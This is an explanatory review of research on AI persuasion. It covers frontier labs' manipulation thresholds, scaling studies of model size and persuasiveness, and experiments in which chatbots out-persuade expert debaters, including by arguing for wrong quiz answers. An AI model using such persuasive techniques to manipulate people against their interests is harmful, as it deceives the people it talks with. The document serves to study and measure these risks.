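Linch sorts persuasive ability into four tiers: the median human, the median professional at their own job, the best humans, and superhuman persuasion, which would be meaningfully better than the best humans in several important ways. Linch's examples of the best humans include Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, Bill Clinton at talking politics in person, and Donald Trump on television and in tweets. Linch's definition of persuasion also covers much more than argument, including holding people's attention, building relationships, founding an ideology or a religion, and changing people's beliefs about what everyone else believes. Given this broad definition, Linch puts current AI between the first two tiers, despite its wins over experts.

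No human is at the top of every field on that list. An AI that equalled Clinton in conversation, Kissinger in negotiation and a leading comedian on stage would be a more complete persuader than anyone who has ever lived, even if it never beat any of them at their own specialty. It would not yet be superhuman under Linch's definition, but it would be under a looser one, so forecasters need to specify whether they are comparing AI with the best person overall or with the best person in each medium.

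It is also hard to give an AI and a politician equal conditions. In speech, both could have the same audience and time, though the AI would need a convincing voice or an avatar. But Kissinger could offer concessions on behalf of the United States, and a president can get attention by announcing a speech. Hiding the speakers' identities would remove much of what makes politicians influential, while revealing them would give the politician an enormous advantage that has little to do with choosing words well.

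Luck also complicates the comparison. Thousands of people try to lead political movements, and those who become famous are the ones whose message suited the moment. Some of their apparently exceptional talent may therefore be good timing, which even a highly skilled AI might not be able to match reliably. Experiments can compare AI and humans in speech or on video, but the ability to lead a movement would show only in elections, donations and membership over several years.

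### Almost anyone, against their own interest

OpenAI's Critical level is an absolute standard, so a test of it doesn't require a human competitor whose preparation and typing speed must be matched. The test does have to specify how long the persuader has, whether it may lie, what it may learn about its target, and whether it may offer money or make threats. It also needs a number for "almost anyone" and a way to decide what is in someone's interest. A cult leader can persuade some followers to give up their savings after months of contact, which is very different from persuading 95% of strangers to do so in an hour.

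The gap between High and Critical matters because an AI could be more persuasive than every human in history and still fail to make most people act against their interest. Such an AI would be superhuman in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI's 2023 rules would have allowed the company to keep developing it. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi welcomed the framework but thought its Critical thresholds seemed too high, given that a mistake could be fatal.

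Average shifts in opinion are weak evidence about this level because they do not show how many people's opinions shifted a lot. A test would need to count how many people comply, but researchers cannot ethically try to talk participants into ruining themselves. They could ask for small sacrifices instead, such as giving up part of a payment for something the participant does not value, though people who agree to a small loss might still refuse a ruinous one.

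In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, and with it the definition that came closest to Altman's prediction. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would now track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed. The last seems likely, since propaganda usually works slowly and people can change their minds back.

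### One conversation or a million

Google's threshold does not require a model to be more persuasive than people. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), introduced it in September 2025, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the current wording. A model reaches "harmful manipulation level 1" if, as people interact with it, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes settings, enough that it could reasonably be expected to add severe harm compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate security for such models, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

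Google DeepMind (2026) measures how well manipulation works (efficacy) and how readily a model attempts it (propensity) to see how a model might approach the threshold. The design resembles the standard persuasion experiment, but the researchers also look at what participants do afterwards. Google's threshold depends on the total damage a model does across its conversations, so a model could cross it while being less persuasive than a good salesperson, and a model that was extremely good at selling harmless products might never come near it.

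Suppose an expert canvasser moves people by 8 points and has 5,000 conversations a year, while an AI moves people by 5 points, the same as an average person, and has a million. (These numbers are invented.) If the effects add up, the canvasser produces 40,000 points of opinion change and the AI produces 5 million, or 125 times as much. But because the AI is no more skilled than an average person, it would still fail a test based on percentiles or a contest with experts, and having more conversations would not enable it to talk almost anyone into acting against their interest.

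The AI would easily pass OpenAI's Medium level, which OpenAI compared to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. OpenAI defined persuasive ability by the quality of human persuasion that a model could produce at almost no cost. The High level is ambiguous because its benchmark, a nationally influential person, has both skill and a huge audience. The AI might match that person's total effect without producing a speech as good. Even then, a million private chats would differ from one famous speech, because people who hear a speech know that others heard it too, which can help them act together.

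Comparisons between persuaders have to hold the number of targets constant or report the result per conversation. Altman's phrase "capable of superhuman persuasion" sounds like a claim about skill, so his forecast should be judged by the result per conversation.

### How to date "well before"

Testing Altman's prediction also requires a date for AI that is "superhuman at general intelligence" and a minimum gap between that date and the arrival of superhuman persuasion. Barnes specified at least a year between persuasive AI and strategic AI, but Altman gave no figure. His threshold is also higher than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means AI that matches humans rather than surpasses them.

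That point is hard to date because current AI is much better at some kinds of work than others. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. When that tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, on an earlier version of the set. But in the same month as the QbitAI report, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that when OpenAI gave its agents research tasks lasting four to eight hours, humans had to step in during more than half of the tasks that succeeded.

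Even on a single test, a model's score can depend on the software used to run it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on puzzles that humans can solve when run with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working memory. The foundation did not claim that Astra had general intelligence.

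One possible marker, from Google's framework, is an AI that can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. A much stricter marker is AI that can run the mines, factories and power plants it needs without any human labour. Even when forecasters agree on a definition, their dates can differ by decades. In an interview Clark describes, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra thought AI could meet the stricter marker within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a median of 50 years.

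People can make Altman's forecast look right or wrong by their choice of tests. It looks right if persuasion means beating experts in a text contest and general intelligence means running the entire economy, but wrong if persuasion means surpassing every politician and general intelligence means high scores in mathematics. Tests of similar difficulty would be fairer, such as beating experts at persuasion in short text conversations and beating experts at most intellectual work that people can do in text. AI had passed the persuasion test by May 2026, when the contests ended. It has passed parts of the intelligence test, such as mathematics problems, but still needs help with long research tasks. By these tests persuasion came first, but its lead can't be measured until AI passes the intelligence test.

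| Test | What would satisfy it | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Beats an average person | A larger persuasive effect than motivated ordinary people achieve in the same time, on the same issues | Randomised experiments against ordinary participants |
| Reaches a high percentile | A rank above a stated share of humans, such as 95% or 99%, with a clear choice between ranking replies and ranking people | Counts of changed minds are best. Ratings of how persuasive a text seems are weaker. |
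| Beats the best available experts | A win over skilled, prepared and well-paid people, under stated rules on honesty, message length and speed | Contests with and without limits on the AI's output, in which neither side knows more about the target |
| Matches the best humans in every medium | Results equal to those of leading persuaders in text, speech, negotiation and mass politics | Voice and video experiments for individual skills; elections, sales and negotiations over several years for the rest |
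| Persuades almost anyone to act against their interest | A stated share of people, such as 95%, take a costly action within a fixed time, without bribes or threats | Compliance with small requests, and records of fraud or manipulation. A direct test would be unethical. |
| Crosses Google's harmful manipulation threshold | Enough change in beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings to add severe harm, compared with a world without generative AI | Google's tests of efficacy and propensity, together with data on how many people the model reaches |
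| Arrives "well before" superhuman general intelligence | One of the persuasion tests, a matching test of general ability, and a minimum gap, all chosen in advance | The dates on which AI passes each test under comparable conditions |

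## The case that larger models add little persuasion

Altman expected AI's persuasive ability to advance faster than its general intelligence. That would be surprising if larger models were hardly more persuasive than smaller ones. Most of the evidence that size makes little difference comes from Kobi Hackenburg and his colleagues. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), which summarizes the British experiments, lists as its first key finding that model size isn't the main driver of persuasion. Hackenburg added that, after suitable training, very small, widely available models could be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones.

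Neither claim implies that AI is a weak persuader. AI still beat the experts in 2026, and Hackenburg and colleagues attributed its advantage to how much information it could produce quickly.

### The first measurement

*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reports the first detailed measurement of how persuasion changes with model size. The experiment ran in April and May 2024, so it is a baseline for later work rather than a measure of today's AI. The most capable models tested were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and all the messages were static.

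The researchers compared 24 models. Twenty-two were open models from five families, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. The researchers started with versions of these that had not yet learned to follow instructions and trained them all on the same 10,000 examples. The choice of examples seems to have mattered little. In a pilot with 2,325 people, they trained one Llama model on three different sets of examples and found no significant difference in persuasiveness among the three resulting models, or between them and Meta's own version.

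Each of the 24 models then wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten American policy positions, such as abolishing the electoral college or banning affirmative action, for a total of 720 messages. About three quarters of the 25,982 participants read one of these messages, 5% read a human-written message that had worked well in an earlier experiment, and the rest read no message.

A model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points. Each increase of one unit in the natural logarithm of the parameter count added 1.26 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.65 to 1.87. The expected gain from replacing a model that has *N*₁ parameters with one that has *N*₂ is therefore

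gain = 1.26 × ln(*N*₂ / *N*₁).

Doubling the parameters adds 0.9 points, and multiplying them by ten adds 2.9. That is half the average effect, which hardly sounds negligible.

Direct comparisons between models suggest a smaller benefit from scale than this line does. The researchers assumed that GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had 300 billion parameters each, which they considered a conservative minimum. According to the line, a model of that size should be 4.7 points more persuasive than one with 7 billion parameters. Yet Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B. Only about 350 people read messages from each of the smallest models, so the researchers could easily have missed a gap of 2 points, but they would probably have detected one of 4.7. None of the models was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages either.

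The trend may flatten for the largest models. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tests several alternatives to a straight line. An S-shaped curve, which rises and then levels off, fitted best, though only modestly better than the straight line. When the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the others, the average error was 1.40 with the S-shaped curve and 1.47 with the straight line. But the two differ most for the models developers are about to build. A model ten times larger than the largest in the experiment would gain less than 1 point on the S-shaped curve, compared with 2.9 points on the straight line.

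The benefit of size also depended on the issue. The slope had a standard deviation of 0.87 across issues. If slopes follow a bell curve, a tenfold increase in parameters would add more than 4.9 points to the persuasive effect on about one issue in six, and would add nothing or reduce the effect on about one in fourteen. Larger models helped more on privatising veterans' healthcare than on affirmative action.

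### Why the researchers expected a ceiling

Hackenburg and colleagues inferred the "imminent ceiling" they described in 2024 from what the larger models were doing better. The slope alone could not justify it, because a log-linear trend has no ceiling.

Each message received a "task completion" score from 0 to 3, with one point each for being mostly in correct English, addressing the right issue and arguing for the right side. Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-4 agreed with these scores 96% of the time, so the researchers used it to score the full set. They also measured each message's length, range of vocabulary, reading difficulty and number of moral and emotional words.

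Of all these features, only task completion reliably predicted how persuasive a model was. Models with an average task completion score of 2 or less had no estimated persuasive effect, while persuasiveness rose steeply between scores of 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, but adjusting for this score reduced the association between size and persuasiveness to close to zero, and it was no longer statistically significant.

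An invented example shows how this could produce the trend. Suppose that any sound message moves readers by 8 points, and that a garbled or off-topic one moves nobody. A small model that writes sound messages 60% of the time will have an average effect of 4.8 points. A larger model that does so 90% of the time will average 7.2, and one that never fails will average 8. The larger models look more persuasive even though their sound messages are no more persuasive than the small model's. A model that never fails cannot improve further in this way, and GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores.

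This convincingly explains why the smallest models did so badly, but it is much less informative about the largest, because a score that stops at 3 cannot distinguish an adequate argument from a brilliant one. The score could account for the whole trend among 2024 models and still miss whatever a much larger model might do better.

The statistical evidence is also indirect. Hackenburg and colleagues planned in advance to measure size, but they did not plan this analysis, and they could not randomly assign task completion to models. Larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways that correlate with staying on topic, and any of these could be the real cause. The researchers wrote in 2024 that the inference "should be held lightly". In the peer-reviewed version, they called task completion a "potential mediator" and said the possible ceiling applied only to their own setting, in which people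 read a single message. They had not trained any of the models to persuade, and they expected that such training might raise the ceiling.

### Scale in conversation

A large model has more opportunity to use its abilities in conversation, because it has to answer objections it could not have predicted. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with 17 models in the 2025 British experiments, before training any of them for persuasion. They fitted one line to all the models, one to the open models with identical post-training, and one to the models post-trained by their developers.

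| Models | Points gained per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models post-trained by their developers | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The evidence that larger models persuade better is strong for the first two rows. A flexible curve that could bend with the data didn't predict the results significantly better than a straight line, which counts against an imminent ceiling, at least in conversation. If larger models persuaded better only because they stayed on topic, the trend should have levelled off once models could do that reliably.

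The gains are small relative to the compute they require, but they add up. The smallest and largest models were 4.8 orders of magnitude apart in training compute, which comes to 7.6 points at 1.59 points per order of magnitude. In the version of the paper accepted by *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues put the persuasive effect of the frontier models at 10.6 points. Much of that effect may therefore have come from scale, but developers cannot repeat an increase that large very often.

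The 2024 experiment with static messages produced the steeper slope, at 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters. Measuring scale in parameters rather than compute hardly affects the comparison, since within the Qwen family that Hackenburg and colleagues used in 2025, 144 times the parameters took 180 times the compute. The slope is probably steeper because the 2024 experiment included models with as few as 70 million parameters, which can barely write, while the smallest in 2025 had 500 million. Among the largest models, conversation has the steeper slope, because the S-shaped curve for static messages gives less than a point per tenfold increase. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested in 2025 that conversation might benefit more from scale than static messages do, and that may well be right for the models people use.

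### Why the developers' own models show no clear trend

People mostly talk to models like those in the last row of the table, where the slope is 0.32 and the interval runs from −1.18 to 1.85. The interval includes zero, so larger commercial models may be no more persuasive than smaller ones. It also includes 1.59, the slope for all the models together, so commercial models may follow the same trend. The 0.32 therefore doesn't prove that scale has stopped working, because failing to detect a trend isn't evidence that there is none.

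Post-training is one reason for the wide interval. In the last of the three British studies, the researchers tested four commercial models in their ordinary form:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 10.51 |
| Grok-3-beta | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 9.05 |

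The two versions of GPT-4o used the same amount of compute, but the newer March version was about 3 points more persuasive than the August one, which is the gain the main trend predicts from a hundredfold increase. A simple line fitted to all four models falls by 0.7 points per tenfold increase in compute. It rises by 0.7 without the March version and falls by 2.4 without the August version. The paper's own estimate uses more models and a better method, but it has the same problem. The commercial models span about a 360-fold range of compute, compared with about 5,000-fold for the open ones, so differences in post-training can easily hide the effect of size.

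The compute figures are also uncertain. The GPT-4.5 figure comes from industry insiders, who suggested that OpenAI used about ten times as much compute as for GPT-4. Random errors in these figures tend to make a slope look flatter than it is.

One result suggests that the commercial trend is flatter. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two groups directly, the slope for commercial models was 1.39 points lower than the slope for open models, with an interval from 0.11 to 2.72. The interval for the commercial models alone just includes 1.83, but the direct comparison fits both groups together, which probably gives a better estimate of how much individual models vary.

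Even so, a flatter trend among commercial models would not prove that size stops helping. The developers of the largest models may have post-trained them in ways that happened to suit persuasion less, which would hide a real benefit of scale. The slope of 1.83 is the better estimate of the effect of size when nothing else changes. It is much harder to predict how much more persuasive a company's next, larger model will be.

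### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Model size is also an imperfect measure of ability, since newer models can often do more than older ones of the same size. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven frontier models from 2025 on 19,145 people. They did not study size, but their results give some idea of whether persuasion improves with general ability.

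An experiment in August 2025 tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The chatbots argued either that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, or that the federal minimum wage should not rise from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Some people in the immigration group watched a 43-second campaign advertisement instead, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

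Talking to a chatbot raised the share of people who supported lower fees by 20.3 percentage points, while the advertisement raised it by 13.5. These figures count supporters, so they are not persuasive effects on the 0 to 100 scale. Participants answered on a five-point scale, where each step equals 25 points out of 100. After this conversion, the chatbots shifted answers by an average of 14.2 points and the advertisement by 10.4.

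The chatbots' advantage may come largely from the format. A typical chatbot wrote 614 words over the conversation and could respond to what the participant said, while the advertisement lasted less than a minute. The comparison is still useful to a campaign deciding how to spend its money, but it does not show that the chatbots were more skilled than the people who made the advertisement.

The minimum wage comparison is weaker still. A technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used an estimate from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the participants. The adjusted estimate was 5.9 percentage points for the advertisement, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

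### From August to November 2025

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in November because they thought a new generation of models had substantially greater general ability. They replaced three of the four models and kept Grok 4. If persuasion depends on general ability, the new models should have been more persuasive.

The average effect across models and arguments was about 17 percentage points in August and 15 in November. But the November experiment included harder tasks, such as persuading supporters of lower fees for illegal immigrants to oppose them, where the effects were only 5 to 9 points. A fairer comparison uses only the two arguments that the chatbots made both times. The table shows how many more people took the chatbot's side than in the control group, in percentage points.

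| August model → November model | Lower fees: August | Lower fees: November | Minimum wage: August | Minimum wage: November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4 | 31.4 | 15.9 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 3 | 20.9 | 25.2 | 14.1 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 | 19.0 | 22.5 | 11.7 | 14.0 |
| Grok 4 → Grok 4 | 18.8 | 19.1 | 12.7 | 10.2 |

The new models did better on immigration but changed little on the minimum wage. But the August and November participants were different. In August, the chatbots gave everyone the same argument, including people who already agreed with it. In November, they always argued against the participant's own view, which can raise the average shift without any improvement in the model. On the five-point scale, even Grok 4's effect rose on both arguments.

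Comparing the new models with Grok 4 roughly corrects for this. Averaged over both arguments, the three new models improved on their predecessors by about 4 percentage points more than Grok 4 did, with a margin of error of just under 4. On the five-point scale, the equivalent gain is about 2 points out of 100, which is within the margin of error. Both figures are rough calculations from Chen and colleagues' published estimates. So the November models probably persuaded somewhat better, but much of the gain comes from one result, Claude on immigration. The correction would mislead if Grok 4 was unusually bad at persuading people who disagree, or if xAI changed it between August and November.

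### Whether general ability explains the results

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made AI substantially more persuasive. In an earlier experiment with other colleagues, they had found that Claude 3.5 was about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, whereas all the models they tested in August 2025 did better. Gains in general ability could explain the difference, but so could the change in participants or the new models' different post-training and style. To isolate the effect of ability, the researchers would have needed to vary it while keeping the rest the same, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with model size.

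The ranking of the models does not support the conclusion either. Chen and colleagues cite Grok 4 as an example of rapid progress because it scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, which was about twice the score of OpenAI's o3. But on the five-point scale, Grok 4 was the least persuasive model on both arguments in August, and it came last again in November.

Instructions had a larger effect than the choice of model, at least for GPT-5. In each experiment, half of the chatbots had a plain instruction to persuade. The other half had the instruction that Hackenburg and colleagues had found most effective in Britain, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. There it had added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of the basic instruction. Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit when they counted how many people took the chatbot's side. But on the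 five-point scale, the instruction to use facts and evidence did slightly better for both issues in both experiments, by the equivalent of 0.1 to 1.6 points out of 100, so the two teams' results differ less than they first appear to.

The averages combine models that responded very differently to the information instruction. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect rose from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, while Gemini 3's fell from 15.9 to 13.6. GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 to 11.0, so it went from the most persuasive of the four models to the least.

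To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues had one AI model suggest which strategies the chatbots were using and another rate 4,790 conversations for each strategy. Opinions shifted most in conversations where the chatbot urged people to act, for instance by signing a petition or calling their representative. GPT-5 did this unusually often when given the plain instruction. Citing sources and numbers was barely associated with persuasion. But the researchers did not assign these strategies at random, and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone who has already started to agree.

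GPT-5's two results differed by 9.4 points, more than the 6.9-point gap between the best and worst models in November. GPT-5 had the same general ability in both conditions, so ability cannot explain why its persuasive effect nearly halved.

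## The case that AI already persuades better than experts

To learn whether AI persuades better than people, researchers have to test both in the same experiment. Comparing models only with each other is not enough, because even a model that ranks last might be more persuasive than most people. This could be true of Grok 4, which came last in both of Chen and colleagues' experiments. Until 2026, experiments that tested both people and AI mostly found them about equally persuasive.

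### Earlier contests

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. Because the studies used different scales, it converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, AI was more persuasive than humans by 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Assuming opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0 to 100 scale, that is a lead of half a point, with an interval from about −1.2 to 2.3 points.

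The average combines very different comparisons, and about three quarters of the variation between their results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Seven of the 12 comparisons used static messages, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the review appeared. The newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed model, format and topic together, AI did much better against humans in dialogues than in static messages. But the same analysis ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe, and it estimated six numbers from 12 results. The researchers warned that it might be fitting noise.

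AI also did about as well as experienced debaters. In *This House Debates AI*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of 100 written debates against 20 of them and ranked sixth out of 21 by average score. Raters thought it was clearer and more confident than the humans, but no more convincing or original. The raters were judging a debate between two other parties, though, which differs from talking to someone who is trying to change your mind.

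In many of these studies, the human persuaders had no particular reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders when they succeeded. In the first experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for answering correctly. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. The persuader argued for the right answer on about half the questions and the wrong one on the rest.

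Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader argued for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was human. Anyone who ignored the persuader would have chosen that answer about half the time, so Claude added roughly 18 percentage points and the humans roughly 10. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers (10.3 points) than for right ones (3.5), partly because people who took the quiz alone got 70% right. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 had no clear overall advantage over the human persuaders from the first experiment.

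Claude's lead also shrank as the quiz went on, starting at about 13 points and falling by about 1 point with each question, while the humans' persuasiveness did not change. People who had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers followed it less often afterwards, 60.5% of the time rather than 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. People may already know the answer to a quiz question, so they can tell when a persuader is wrong. That is much harder with a question such as whether Britain should keep its monarchy.

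### Stronger opponents

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), later revised and renamed *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders who were much harder to beat. Its four studies, run between October 2025 and May 2026, included 18,978 conversations in which a human or an AI tried to persuade one of 6,923 participants.

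The first study compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters. The second study brought back 43 of the debaters after coaching and added a version of the AI that had to write as briefly and slowly as a person. The last two used professional canvassers, who first argued about policy and then asked for donations to charity.

The three policy studies used the same ten stances on British policy, which included raising the state pension age, legalising assisted suicide and backing a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory. Software randomly assigned each participant to a human or an AI as they arrived, without telling them which. Participants could leave after two turns and had to stop after ten. Half the conversations lasted at least 14 minutes.

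To find talented amateurs, the researchers held a four-round tournament over three weeks, with 1,154 people and 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. Besides wages and prizes for the top performers, the tournament winners and debaters earned up to about £15 per conversation, depending on how persuasive they were compared with the AI. These bonuses averaged £159 per debater.

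| Persuaders | Selection and preparation | Persuasive effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Representative of the UK, no preparation | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in the tournament; about three hours of practice | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) |
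| 56 elite debaters | Average of nine years in competition; eight hours of paid research | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) |
| 43 coached elite debaters | The same debaters after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) |
| AI | Six models, with instructions to concentrate on information | About 12.9 |

The AI was nearly three times as persuasive as the random laypeople and about 55% more persuasive than the debaters before coaching. The three groups of skilled humans performed similarly, with overlapping intervals. The canvassers had held thousands of conversations on doorsteps and in the street, but they showed no visible advantage over the amateurs who had won an online tournament, at least in typed arguments about policy.

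Hackenburg and colleagues also report that the AI converted 48% of the people who initially opposed the stance, while the human groups converted between 24% and 34%. Some of these conversions may have been small changes in opinion, because a person who starts just below the middle of the scale needs to move only a few points to end up above it.

### Coaching and the search for a human who could win

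The coaching let the debaters study their AI opponent in unusual detail. Over two four-hour sessions, they could argue with it, read its instructions, and review their own earlier conversations, with a note of how much each one had persuaded the other person. At any point in a transcript, they could ask what the AI would have written instead.

They did change how they argued. Their messages became 19% longer and they made 54% more factual claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so they may not have improved at all. Compared with the AI in the same study, their deficit went from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 afterwards. (These gaps are larger than the table suggests because the AI averaged 13.9 points in the first two studies and did less well in the third.)

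Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two studies, because an average can hide a few exceptional individuals. They had 318 estimates for 275 people, since the coached debaters counted twice. None exceeded the AI's effect. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, which was 4.0 points below the AI's.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The statistical method pulls each person's estimate towards the average of their group, because a few lucky conversations can make anybody look gifted. A typical debater had only 18 conversations in the first study. If shifts in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points (again an assumed figure), the margin of error for that debater is

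1.96 × 20 / √18 ≈ 9 points.

With that much noise, a debater who really matched the AI would be hard to identify. The researchers repeated the analysis without pulling the estimates toward each other, and three of the 318 estimates were then significantly above the AI's. If the humans had been just as persuasive as the AI, chance should have produced about 16, so these three are not evidence that some debaters were better. The study gives good reason to think that people who can beat the AI in this format are rare, but it could not have identified one with confidence.

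The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and in every demographic, political and psychological group the researchers examined, though its lead was not statistically significant in three of the 49 groups. The lead was larger among people who initially favoured the stance less, and somewhat larger among those who knew less about the issue.

The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. According to Clark, the two Claude models were the most persuasive, followed by those from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Hackenburg and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 consistently performed best, and they chose it for the donation study. The ranking does not cleanly test whether newer models persuade better, because the studies did not all use the same models.

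### Why the AI won

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Over seven replies, the AI wrote about 2,060 words and the debater 380. Hackenburg and colleagues call this writing speed "throughput", and they tested how much it mattered by removing the AI's advantage.

They delayed the AI's replies by an average of 92 seconds and told it to write about 51 words at a time. The models followed the length instruction only loosely, so the researchers changed it every day to bring the overall average back to the debaters' level. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of the planned data already collected, the next day's target was

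(*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*).

Suppose a model is halfway through and has averaged 60 words instead of 51. Its new target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words, which makes up for the excess.

With these limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one, so almost its entire lead over the coached debaters depended on writing more or writing faster. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The comparison also slightly favored the humans, because coaching had lengthened their messages to about 60 words while the AI still had to match their average length from before the coaching.

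Participants' ratings suggest that the AI mainly lost information when it had to be brief. Their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, while their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them fell by only about half as much. They also found the restricted AI more human.

#### Counting claims

A more direct measure is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of humans and AIs in the first two studies, persuasive effect rose with the logarithm of this number, whether or not the claims were accurate. The fit was close, with the number of claims accounting for 89% of the variation between group averages. Written as an equation,

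effect = *a* + *b* × ln(claims).

The two versions of the AI give a rough value for *b* of 4.2 / ln(37 / 12), or about 3.7. Doubling the number of claims would then add about 2.6 points. As with model size, each extra claim adds less than the one before.

The British experiments of 2025 had already linked persuasion to the number of claims the AI made. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When told to concentrate on information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight persuasion strategies tested, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point gain in persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38).

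That straight-line rule predicts that going from 12 claims to 37 would add 7.5 points, but the actual difference in the 2026 contests was 4.2. A smaller gain would be expected if returns diminish, since the 2026 models made more claims than most of the 2025 models.

The number of claims is probably a large part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6, or 54%, which implies that they went from about three per conversation to between four and five. The restricted AI made 12 in messages of similar length but only tied with them. According to the logarithmic equation above, it should have won by more than 3 points. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or perhaps slow, clipped replies hurt the AI in some other way. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared humans with AI at equal numbers of claims, the humans were 1.4 points ahead, though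 the interval just included zero.

The 2025 experiments contain a similar mismatch. One method of training open models to persuade increased their persuasive effect by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the added claims would explain less than a fifth of the gain. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 was much less persuasive when instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence.

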